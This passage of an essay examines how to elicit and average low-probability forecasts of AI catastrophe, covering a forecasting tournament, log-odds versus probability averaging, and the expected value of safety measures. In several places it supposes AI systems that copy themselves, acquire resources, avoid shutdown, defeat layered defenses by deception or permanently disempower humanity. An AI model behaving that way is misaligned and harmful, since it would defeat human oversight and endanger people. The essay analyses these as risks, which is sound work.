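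So a habit of overestimating small risks can be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But their doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another still stands. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because elections have so little to do with aliens. Similarly, a forecaster could do well on a thousand questions about earthquakes, bank failures and aircraft accidents without knowing anything about superintelligence. Such a test would show whether she can estimate small probabilities when she has useful evidence, which is only part of what the AI question requires.

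Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score also pushes estimates up, because anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range.

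The argument about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, but the argument about scoring is weaker. Under the log score, a forecaster's best answer is the average of the probabilities she considers possible. As with the two raffles, that average is much nearer the top of her range than the bottom. But it is also the right figure to use for decisions, so the score doesn't reward exaggeration.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that it also applies to low estimates. If no record can show that 1% is more accurate than one in a million, none can show the reverse. They don't discuss reasons for underestimating the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI development carry the burden of proof. That political view doesn't make a low probability more accurate. One of their readers asked how they could be so unsure about the risk and still be confident that restricting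 AI development would probably increase it.

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his colleagues had attacked research into "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, on related grounds. They called this research a masquerade and wanted people to prepare for extreme events instead of estimating their probability. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply defending the research, questions how anyone could justify very costly precautions without judging, at least implicitly, how likely the disaster is. But it accepts that nobody knows how much superforecasting methods improve judgments about rare, high-impact events.

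### Five percent or one in 15 million

Records are useful only if the numbers in them express what people believe, and for small probabilities the numbers can change enormously depending on how the question is asked. The clearest example comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

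The researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

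The estimated probability of extinction fell by just under five percentage points, which cut the odds by a factor of nearly 800,000. That is a change of 13.6 in log-odds, about three times the distance between 0.01% and 1%. If asking in a new way can change the answer this much, we can't treat either answer as a measurement of what these people believed.

The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The quiz researchers had also asked for odds to give people room for extreme answers, but they didn't show participants a list of rare events first. Perhaps people associate percentages with elections and "1 in X" with lotteries, and only want to say that extinction is very unlikely. Or they may have compared extinction with the listed events and judged it slightly less likely than a baby growing up to be president.

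In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader proposed an experiment that could separate the two explanations. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. The other would see more ordinary events written as "1 in X" chances, such as rolling a five with a die. If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible. The opposite result would point to the format.

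Even if the examples changed the answers, they may have improved them. Someone who writes 5% for extinction may not have noticed that this makes it 15,000 times as likely as her own death by lightning. Once she notices, she may decide 5% was careless. But the frequency of lightning deaths isn't evidence about AI, so if she changes her answer, she may just as easily be copying the scale of the examples.

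Other surveys have the same weakness. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the 2% in the tournament's survey. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, which describes another poll, warns that people may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on the wording and the available options.

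An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it had probably affected the tournament's own participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This seems likely, but a smaller effect could still be very large. Another commenter pointed out that a thousandfold drop among superforecasters would be much smaller than the public's. That drop would take the superforecasters' median for AI extinction from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. The tournament didn't ask them the question in the other format, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed.

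### What the tournament's participants said

The tournament included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures are dated because participants stopped revising them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

People within each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1%, and another quarter gave figures that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish from zero on the report's graph. So someone deferring to superforecasters could find support for either 1% or 0.01%.

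Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they didn't have to fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings give some support to the charge that the high estimates are overconfident, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

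The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid people partly for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities for every kind of extinction. They may have had better judgment, or they may just have known what the others thought. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants can use the published medians to guess each other's answers, which would bring the estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

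In a later project, the institute recruited 22 people from the two ends of the AI debate. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview the institute's research director about the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put AI risk by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. They looked for questions whose answers by 2030 might narrow the gap, and expected even the best of these to close it by only about one percentage point.

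The skeptics said they would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That change would close less than 4% of the original gap in percentage points, but about 40% of it in log-odds. The skeptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, so they didn't expect to move much on either scale.

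Timing explained a good deal of the disagreement. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics gave 30%. Someone who gives a near-zero probability for this century may therefore be confident that the danger will come later, rather than that it will never come. Moderating that person's estimate means asking how well anyone can predict when the danger would come.

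### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. Thirty-eight questions would be too few to distinguish 1% from 0.01% even if all of them had been about events that unlikely, and most were about ordinary matters such as test scores and hydrogen prices. But the result does mean that the tournament gives little support for dismissing one side's estimates because the other side forecasts better. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate,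 although Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if we trust anyone's figures, we should trust those of forecasting experts over those of AI experts.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. On three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

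All four results largely reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. The evidence in favor of the experts is therefore much closer to a single likelihood ratio of between two and four than to the 65:1 or so that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were independent. On green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected, the experts' forecasts were further off. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected more change of every kind.

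Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always gives such events almost no chance will do well on a short list of questions, whether his reasons are good or bad. For the same reason, the record of the man who forecasts 0.01% looks better than the woman's until one of the events occurs.

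### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which sets out methods for such tournaments, describes part of the difficulty. People tend to give a tiny probability too much weight when a question draws their attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. So asking people about extinction may itself raise their estimates.

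One remedy it proposes is for researchers to name a probability and ask how large a disaster would have to be to be that unlikely, rather than name a disaster and ask how likely it is. For example, a forecaster might estimate the pandemic death toll that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded. This works for harms that vary in size, but it helps less with a permanent loss of control to AI, which has no obvious scale.

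Another remedy is to split a remote event into conditional steps. Someone who reaches 0.01% by multiplying two 1% steps can examine each 1% separately and compare it with more familiar risks. When the tournament's organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AI as capable as humans, or AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2070, the forecasters' estimate of AI extinction risk more than quadrupled. The increase showed how much of their low estimate came from doubting that such AI would arrive by then. But errors in the steps also multiply. If both steps should be 3%, the right answer is 0.09%, nine times the original.

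The paper also recommends the log score over the Brier score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who calls something impossible loses at most one point if it happens, and can make up the loss on other questions. The log score gives forecasters a stronger reason to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, but it makes accurate records more important. If someone wrongly records that an event happened, a forecaster who said 0.01% gets a penalty of 9.2, while one who said 1% gets 4.6.

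In its 2025 summary, the Forecasting Research Institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work. A useful test would be to ask people in several formats about rare events whose frequencies are known, and see which format gives the most accurate answers. Researchers could then use that format to ask about AI. The answers would depend less on the question's phrasing, though the people answering would have no more evidence about AI than before.

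## Should disagreeing estimates be averaged as probabilities or as log-odds?

Many people moderate their estimates by giving some weight to those who disagree with them. Suppose a woman thinks a catastrophe is 99% likely, learns that an equally thoughtful man puts it at 0.01%, and moves part of the way towards his estimate. Doing this on the probability scale is mixing, with his estimate as the anchor, while doing it in log-odds is scaling towards his estimate.

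If they average probabilities, she has to give his view a weight of about 9% to move from 99% to 90%, and he has to give hers a weight of only 1% to move from 0.01% to 1%. If they average log-odds, those weights rise to about 17% and 33%. If they give both views equal weight, they meet at 49.5% by averaging probabilities and at about 9% by averaging log-odds.

### One pair of estimates, two averages

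In a less extreme disagreement, one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, another puts it at 10%, and we have no reason to trust one more than the other. The ordinary average is 5.0%.

To average in log-odds, we multiply the experts' odds together and take the root, which gives the geometric mean of odds. For *n* experts:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The odds here are 1:9,999 and 1:9. The square root of 9,999 × 9 is about 300, so the combined odds are about 1:300, a probability of 0.33%. That is about a fifteenth of the ordinary average.

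Now suppose the first expert says one in a billion instead of 0.01%. The ordinary average stays at 5.0%, while the log-odds average falls to 0.001%. Supporters of log-odds averaging object that if she has inside information, it has almost no effect on the ordinary average, while supporters of ordinary averaging object that if she is careless with small numbers, her error can largely determine the log-odds average.

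### Why average in log-odds?

One advantage of averaging log-odds rather than probabilities is that a group gets the same answer whether its members update on new evidence before or after averaging, as long as they all agree on how strong the evidence is. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because the group behaves like one person following Bayes' rule.

Suppose two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and 10%, then learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. This adds the same amount to each expert's log-odds, and so to the average of their log-odds, which rises to the equivalent of 3.2% whether they update before or after averaging. If they average the probabilities instead, the order matters. Updating the average of 5.0% gives 34.5%, but updating each estimate and then averaging gives 26.4%.

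This counts against ordinary averaging less than it seems to. Suppose exactly one of the experts is right, and we can't tell which. The new evidence was nearly twice as likely if the expert who said 10% was right, so we should give that expert a weight of about 65%. Averaging the updated estimates with that weight gives 34.5%, the same as averaging before updating. The 26.4% comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has favored one expert.

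Log-odds averaging has also done well in tests. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions on geopolitics. The log-odds average got lower (better) Brier scores than the ordinary average or the median. The next table gives Brier scores on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events.

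| Way of combining forecasts | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Average of log-odds, sharpened | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The log-odds average beats the ordinary average in both columns. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about twice as much as switching to log-odds. The last row sharpens the forecast by multiplying the average log-odds by about 1.5. That number was chosen after the outcomes were known, so the row probably slightly overstates how much sharpening helps.

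These results are good evidence for ordinary questions but weak evidence for very unlikely catastrophes. About 36% of the Metaculus questions turned out "yes". When every estimate lies between 10% and 90%, the two averages usually differ by three percentage points or less. In an older experiment with trivia questions, where estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, the two averages were about equally accurate. The Brier score barely distinguishes 0.33% from 5%, so even a large set of rare events might not show which average was better.

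One reply to the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation that suggests why log-odds averaging does well. Forecasters all watch the same stream of news, but each stops at a random moment and reports a probability. Those with more extreme forecasts have usually watched for longer and know more, so they deserve the extra weight that log-odds averaging gives them. This explanation is plausible for election forecasts, but less so for AI catastrophe, because someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10% mostly know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them.

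Sharpening is harder still to apply to AI. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found a theoretical case for pushing a group's average away from the forecasters' shared starting point, assuming each extra forecaster adds less information than the last. For a large group, they recommend a factor of about 1.73, or √3. Suppose half the group says 0.01% and half says 10%. Sharpening their log-odds average away from 50% gives 0.005%, which is lower than anyone's estimate. Sharpening it away from 1% gives 0.15%. The group would therefore have to agree on its starting point before using the method.

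### Each average suits a score

Neyman and Roughgarden also connect each average to one of the scoring rules. Reporting an average of the two experts' forecasts should score better than reporting one of the forecasts at random, and they ask how much improvement we can guarantee whatever happens.

Under the Brier score, the ordinary average of 5.0% beats a random pick between the two forecasts by 0.0025 whether or not the catastrophe happens, because the improvement equals their variance. Any other combined forecast would do worse than the average in one of the two cases.

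Under the log score, the log-odds average of 0.33% has the same property, with an improvement of 0.049 either way. The improvement if the catastrophe happens, minus the improvement if it doesn't, works out as:

ln(*o*) − average of ln(*o*ᵢ)

This is zero when the combined log-odds equal the average log-odds. So each rule gives the best guarantee under its own score, and the theorem doesn't help someone choose an average if they have no reason to prefer one score.

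### What if only one expert is right?

If exactly one of the two experts is right and we can't tell which, the law of total probability gives the ordinary average, 5.0%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* bases much of its argument on this situation and claims that the log-odds average is never correct.

That claim goes too far for a single yes-or-no question. If both experts assess the same evidence, and each makes random errors that are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds, then the average of their log-odds is the natural estimate of what someone who made no errors would say, just as the average of two readings from an unsteady thermometer is the natural estimate of the temperature.

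But even then, 0.33% is only the middle of a range. The experts are 7 units apart in log-odds, which suggests a typical error of about 5 for each expert and about 3.5 for their average. If we know nothing else and assume a bell curve in log-odds with that spread, the expected probability is about 7%, which is higher than the ordinary average for the same reason as with the two raffles. Someone who averages log-odds because the experts are noisy therefore still has to account for the uncertainty that remains in the average.

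An example from an online debate about the two averages shows the practical danger of averaging log-odds. Two surveyors inspect a holiday rental. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other gives 0.00000000001%. The ordinary average is 25%, and the log-odds average is about one in three million. A guest who trusted the log-odds average would stay the night, but almost anyone who heard both estimates would sleep elsewhere.

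Another participant objected that neither figure is believable. Buildings that engineers call unsafe often stand for years, so a 50% chance of collapse in one night is absurd. If the second surveyor's figure held every night, the house would have a better than 99% chance of standing for 100 million years. On this view, the guest should ignore both surveyors and ask how often rentals collapse.

The objection shows that 25% is too high, but the guest should still leave, because even a 1% chance that the first surveyor has seen something real makes the chance of collapse tonight 0.5%. The second surveyor has probably reported a model's output without allowing for a mistake in the model. If she had moderated her estimate, it would have had far less effect on the log-odds average. Averaging in log-odds therefore gives the most influence to whoever has allowed least for error.

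Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, because one person's high estimate stops the average from falling below a certain level. If nine experts say 0.01% and a tenth says 99%, the average is 9.9%, however good the nine are at forecasting. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.04%.

Extreme probabilities also don't always reflect stronger evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts predicting the next 20 flips of a coin. The first thinks the coin is fair, so gives every possible sequence a chance of about one in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The 10% is less extreme but more surprising, because nobody would single out that sequence without some special reason. Averaging the two estimates as log-odds would give that sequence a probability of only about 0.03%.

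The replies to the essay include two cases with nearly identical estimates, where the outlier is wrong in one and right in the other. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The ordinary average is about 1%, and anyone who bought tickets on that basis would lose a lot of money. In the second, ten people see a stretch of genetic code and estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains it. Nine reason from the length of the code and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. A formula that uses only the ten estimates cannot distinguish the two cases.

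The right answer sometimes lies outside the range of the estimates. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each finds separate evidence against a claim, and both end at 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by 3, so together they divide the odds by 9, and the right answer is 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Averaging their estimates, whether as probabilities or as log-odds, gives 25% in both cases. Two people who compare their views on AI should therefore become more worried if they independently discovered different dangers, but not if they read the same essay.

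Even when we're certain that one of the experts is right but don't know which, we have to average the quantity we need. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year, another gives it 0.1%, and we think they're equally likely to be right. The institution will last 10 years on average if the first expert is right and 1,000 if the second is, so we should expect it to last 505 years. Averaging the yearly probabilities gives a 5.05% chance of failure this year, which would imply a lifetime of only about 20 years if it stayed constant. But it falls over time, because each year of survival makes the second expert more likely to be right. People who combine yearly estimates of AI risk have to adjust for this before converting the result into a figure for the century.

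### Splitting catastrophe into kinds

Averaging in log-odds also has the formal drawback that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose two people both give a 99% chance of AI catastrophe. One gives 98% to extinction and 1% to a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. The other reverses these figures.

If we ask them only about catastrophe, both methods of averaging give 99%. If we ask about extinction and loss of control separately, averaging in log-odds gives 41.3% for each. The two are defined as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 82.6%, although both people said 99%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 49.5% for each, and the total is still 99%.

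*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same point with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

One of the replies suggests rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which would give each event a third. But then the first event's probability depends on which other questions we ask. It is 32.5% if we ask about that event alone and 33.3% if we ask about all three. Splitting up the alternatives can never lower it, so we would know before hearing the extra answers that they wouldn't count against the event. This is a problem because a sensible person shouldn't be able to predict which way new information will move her estimate.

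The effect can be large for catastrophes. Suppose the expert at 0.01% in the earlier example thinks extinction is nine times as likely as loss of control, and the expert at 10% thinks the reverse. They also disagree about how humanity would avoid catastrophe. The first gives 99% to nobody building superintelligence and 0.99% to people building it safely, while the second gives 10% and 80%. For each list of outcomes in the table, we take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescale the results to sum to 100%.

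| Outcomes on the list | Combined chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 0.33% |
| Extinction; loss of control; no catastrophe | 0.20% |
| Catastrophe; superintelligence never built; built safely | 0.78% |

The experts' beliefs are the same in every row, but dividing catastrophe into kinds makes it look less likely, and dividing survival into kinds makes catastrophe look more likely. Ordinary averaging gives 5.0% in every row. A group could avoid the problem by agreeing to use only the first list, but it's hard to see why it should prefer that list.

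### *Dissolving AI Risk*

The main estimate in Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* depended on which average he used. He put the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe at about 1.6%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own estimate was 15%.

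Bates based it on a six-step argument from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Catastrophe occurs only if every step comes true, and the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
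| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying these gives 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%. The self-described experts were more worried, mainly because they gave the fifth step a probability of 75.9%.

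Bates thought that multiplying averages hid how uncertain people were about each step, so he built 5,000 synthetic forecasts instead. For each forecast, a computer separately picked one respondent's answer at random for every step, then multiplied the six answers together. A synthetic forecast might therefore combine the views of six different people.

Many of the synthetic forecasts were very low because a single low answer makes the product low, and no later answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that unchanged. Just over half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more.

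The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds in these 5,000 forecasts. Their ordinary average is about 9.6%. Critics argued that the ordinary average is the right one if the forecasts describe worlds we might be living in, as Bates said they did. A calculation supports them. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

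He had taken the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite the many places they could apparently live. Bates borrowed an illustration from Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and makes ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to see none. The average misleads here because it is a number of civilizations, and we wanted the probability that there are any. But the synthetic forecasts are already probabilities. If God flips a coin to decide whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, our risk is the average, 18%.

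One critic made the same point with a bet. You win $80 if two coins both land heads, and lose $20 otherwise. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, which gives the bet an expected value of $5. The log-odds average is 9%, and anyone who relied on it would refuse the bet.

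Bates replied that both averages had a plausible defence and that he only weakly preferred the geometric one. He cared much more about the spread of the forecasts. He argued that a funder should prepare for both a low-risk world and a high-risk world, and pay to find out which one we are in, rather than prepare for an average that may describe neither.

To explain this, he imagined a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by a bad electrician named Smith have a 50% chance, and all others have a 1% chance. The owner should find out who wired her house, because she should sell or rewire it if Smith did the work but can leave it alone if he didn't.

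This is a good reason to look at the spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. For the overall risk to be 10%, about 18% of the houses must be Smith's. An insurer who can't tell which houses are Smith's has to charge for a 10% risk. If he averaged the risks in log-odds, he would charge for a 2.3% risk, and his premiums would cover less than a quarter of the claims.

Bates averaged in log-odds for both figures, taking the geometric mean of the odds for each of the six steps before multiplying to get 18.7%, and of the odds for the products to get 1.6%. Log-odds averaging tends to give a higher result than ordinary averaging for the steps, where the average answer is always above 50%, and a lower result for the products, most of which are far below 50%. With ordinary averages, the result is about 9.6% whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplying, as long as the steps are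 drawn independently. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore reflects two opposite effects of log-odds averaging, as well as people's uncertainty about the steps.

### Mixing the steps of different people

Some critics were more worried about the synthetic forecasts than about the average. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. If one of them understands AI better, that person is probably right about all six steps. But a synthetic forecast picks between their estimates at random for each step, so it will nearly always include at least one 10%.

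The table separates this effect from the choice of average, both for these two people and for the survey.

| | Two people: probabilities | Two people: log-odds | Survey: probabilities | Survey: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's six answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Each step drawn from a random person | 2.6% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 1.6% |

In the survey, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities divides the result by at least six, while mixing the respondents' answers divides it by less than two. Bates found only modest correlations between people's answers to different steps. He accepted that ignoring the correlations might have cut his result by about half, but thought this was tolerable when people were uncertain about the order of magnitude.

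The headline figure is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He had also changed every answer of 0% to 1%, and every 100% to 99%, because 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds and a single 0% would have made the whole average zero. The choice of 1% was arbitrary. If one of the 42 people answered 0% to a step, replacing that answer with 0.01% instead of 1% would have lowered the headline figure by about a tenth, but changed the ordinary average by less than a thousandth of its value.

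## How does the choice change the expected value of reducing AI risk?

Expected value is linear in probability. If a raffle has 100 tickets and a $10,000 prize, each ticket is worth $100, whether it's the first you buy or the last. Similarly, removing one percentage point of risk prevents the same expected loss whether the risk falls from 99% to 98% or from 1% to zero. Writing *p* for the risk without a safety measure, *p*′ for the risk with it, and *V* for what humanity would lose in a catastrophe:

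value of the measure = (*p* − *p*′) × *V*

The value of a safety measure depends on how much it would reduce the risk at the new estimate, which in turn depends on how the measure works. The move from 99% to 90% is about nine times as large in percentage points as the move from 0.01% to 1%, but it isn't necessarily nine times as important for decisions, because changing an estimate doesn't itself make anyone safer.

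### Three kinds of safety measure

Suppose engineers can repair a flaw in one type of AI system, and the flaw has a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. The repair removes 0.005 percentage points of risk. Neither move in the running example changes the repair's value if the person has changed their mind only about other dangers. This can't hold for every repair, since someone whose total estimate is 0.01% can't believe that a repair removes half a percentage point of risk.

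Now suppose they build an emergency shutdown system that would work in half the cases where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe. It removes half the risk, so its value is proportional to *p*. Raising *p* from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the system's value by 100, while lowering *p* from 99% to 90% cuts its value by 9%.

If layers of defense are independent, halving one layer's probability of failure halves the total risk. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, got 2.6% by multiplying five such probabilities. But one clever deception might defeat several layers at once, and strengthening a single layer would then achieve less. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a layered model of AI risk by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favor one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely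 than it first appears.

A safety measure might also lower the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount, *δ*. If *δ* is small:

*p* − *p*′ ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × *δ*

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and shrinks towards zero at both ends. It rises from 0.0001 to 0.0099 when the probability moves from 0.01% to 1%, and from 0.0099 to 0.09 when the probability moves from 99% to 90%. Both moves therefore make the risk-reduction measure more valuable.

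| What the measure does | Effect of 0.01% to 1% on its value | Effect of 99% to 90% on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a fixed number of percentage points | none | none |
| Removes a fixed fraction of the risk | multiplies it by 100 | cuts it by 9% |
| Lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount | multiplies it by 99 | multiplies it by 9 |

Someone who raises their probability of catastrophe to 1% should place much more value on both shutdown systems and measures that shift the log-odds. Someone who lowers theirs to 90% should value shutdown systems slightly less but measures that shift the log-odds much more, because they now think humanity has a better chance of being saved.

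The formula requires the risk without the measure, but people sometimes estimate the risk with the measure in place. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, someone might put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.01% because he expects safety researchers to succeed. He should then value their work far more than he would if the risk were 0.01% without it.

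### When does a measure shift the log-odds?

In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed "Death with Dignity", a strategy that measures achievements by how much they raise the log-odds of humanity surviving AI. He chose this measure because he thought the chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it at about 0%. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of "dignity". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts the goal of maximizing log-odds and objects only to his framing as demotivating.

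Another problem with the goal is that the value of a bit depends on the starting probability. One bit raises the chance of survival by about half a percentage point when the chance of catastrophe is 99.5%, but by about 17 points when it is 50%. Yudkowsky recognized this, and wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about as likely as not.

Bits and percentage points rank projects with the same starting point identically when their effects are certain, but can rank them differently when the effects are uncertain. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. One project would certainly double the odds of survival, a gain of one bit, which raises the chance to about 2%. Another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 50%, and otherwise does nothing. The second project raises the overall chance to 5.9%, but its average gain is only 0.66 bits. Someone who maximized average bits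 would choose the first project and give up about two-thirds of the chance of survival that the second would provide.

Log-odds are more useful for describing how safety work affects the chance of survival. An extra hour of study hardly changes a student's chance of passing an exam if she is far below or far above the pass mark, but it may matter a great deal if she is close to it. AI safety may be similar if humanity needs a certain amount of progress before someone builds superintelligence and nobody knows how much. If that uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, each unit of progress raises the log-odds of survival by the same amount. An ordinary bell curve gives similar results. The moves in the running examples then multiply the value of a little extra progress by about 67 and 7, rather than 99 and 9.

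Lowering the estimated probability of catastrophe from 99% to 90% makes work that reduces the risk about nine times as valuable, but only if the work improves the odds slightly. A discovery that divided the odds of catastrophe by 1,000 would take 99% down to 9% and 90% down to 0.9%. Those are reductions of about 90 and 89 percentage points, so the discovery would be worth about 1% less at the lower estimate.

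It also matters why someone moderated their estimate. Suppose the woman moved to 90% because she gives an 18.4% chance that her argument is broken, in which case she would believe 50%. A small measure that shifts the log-odds achieves little if her argument is sound and much more if it is broken, so she has to average its value over the two cases:

0.816 × 0.0099 + 0.184 × 0.25 = 0.054

This is about 5.5 times its value at 99%, not nine times. If the man moved to 1% because he has a 2% doubt and a fallback of 50%, the measure becomes about 51 times as valuable to him, not 99 times. For both of them, most of the measure's value now comes from the case where their original argument is wrong, so they should favor research that would still help in that case.

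### What is survival worth?

Many projects pay off only if humanity survives. A pension that starts in 2060 is worth almost nothing to the woman while she is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone first. If she moves to 90%, her chance of collecting it rises from 1% to 10%, which makes the pension ten times as valuable to her. The man's move from 0.01% to 1% makes it only about 1% less valuable to him. So for projects like this, the woman's change of mind matters much more than the man's.

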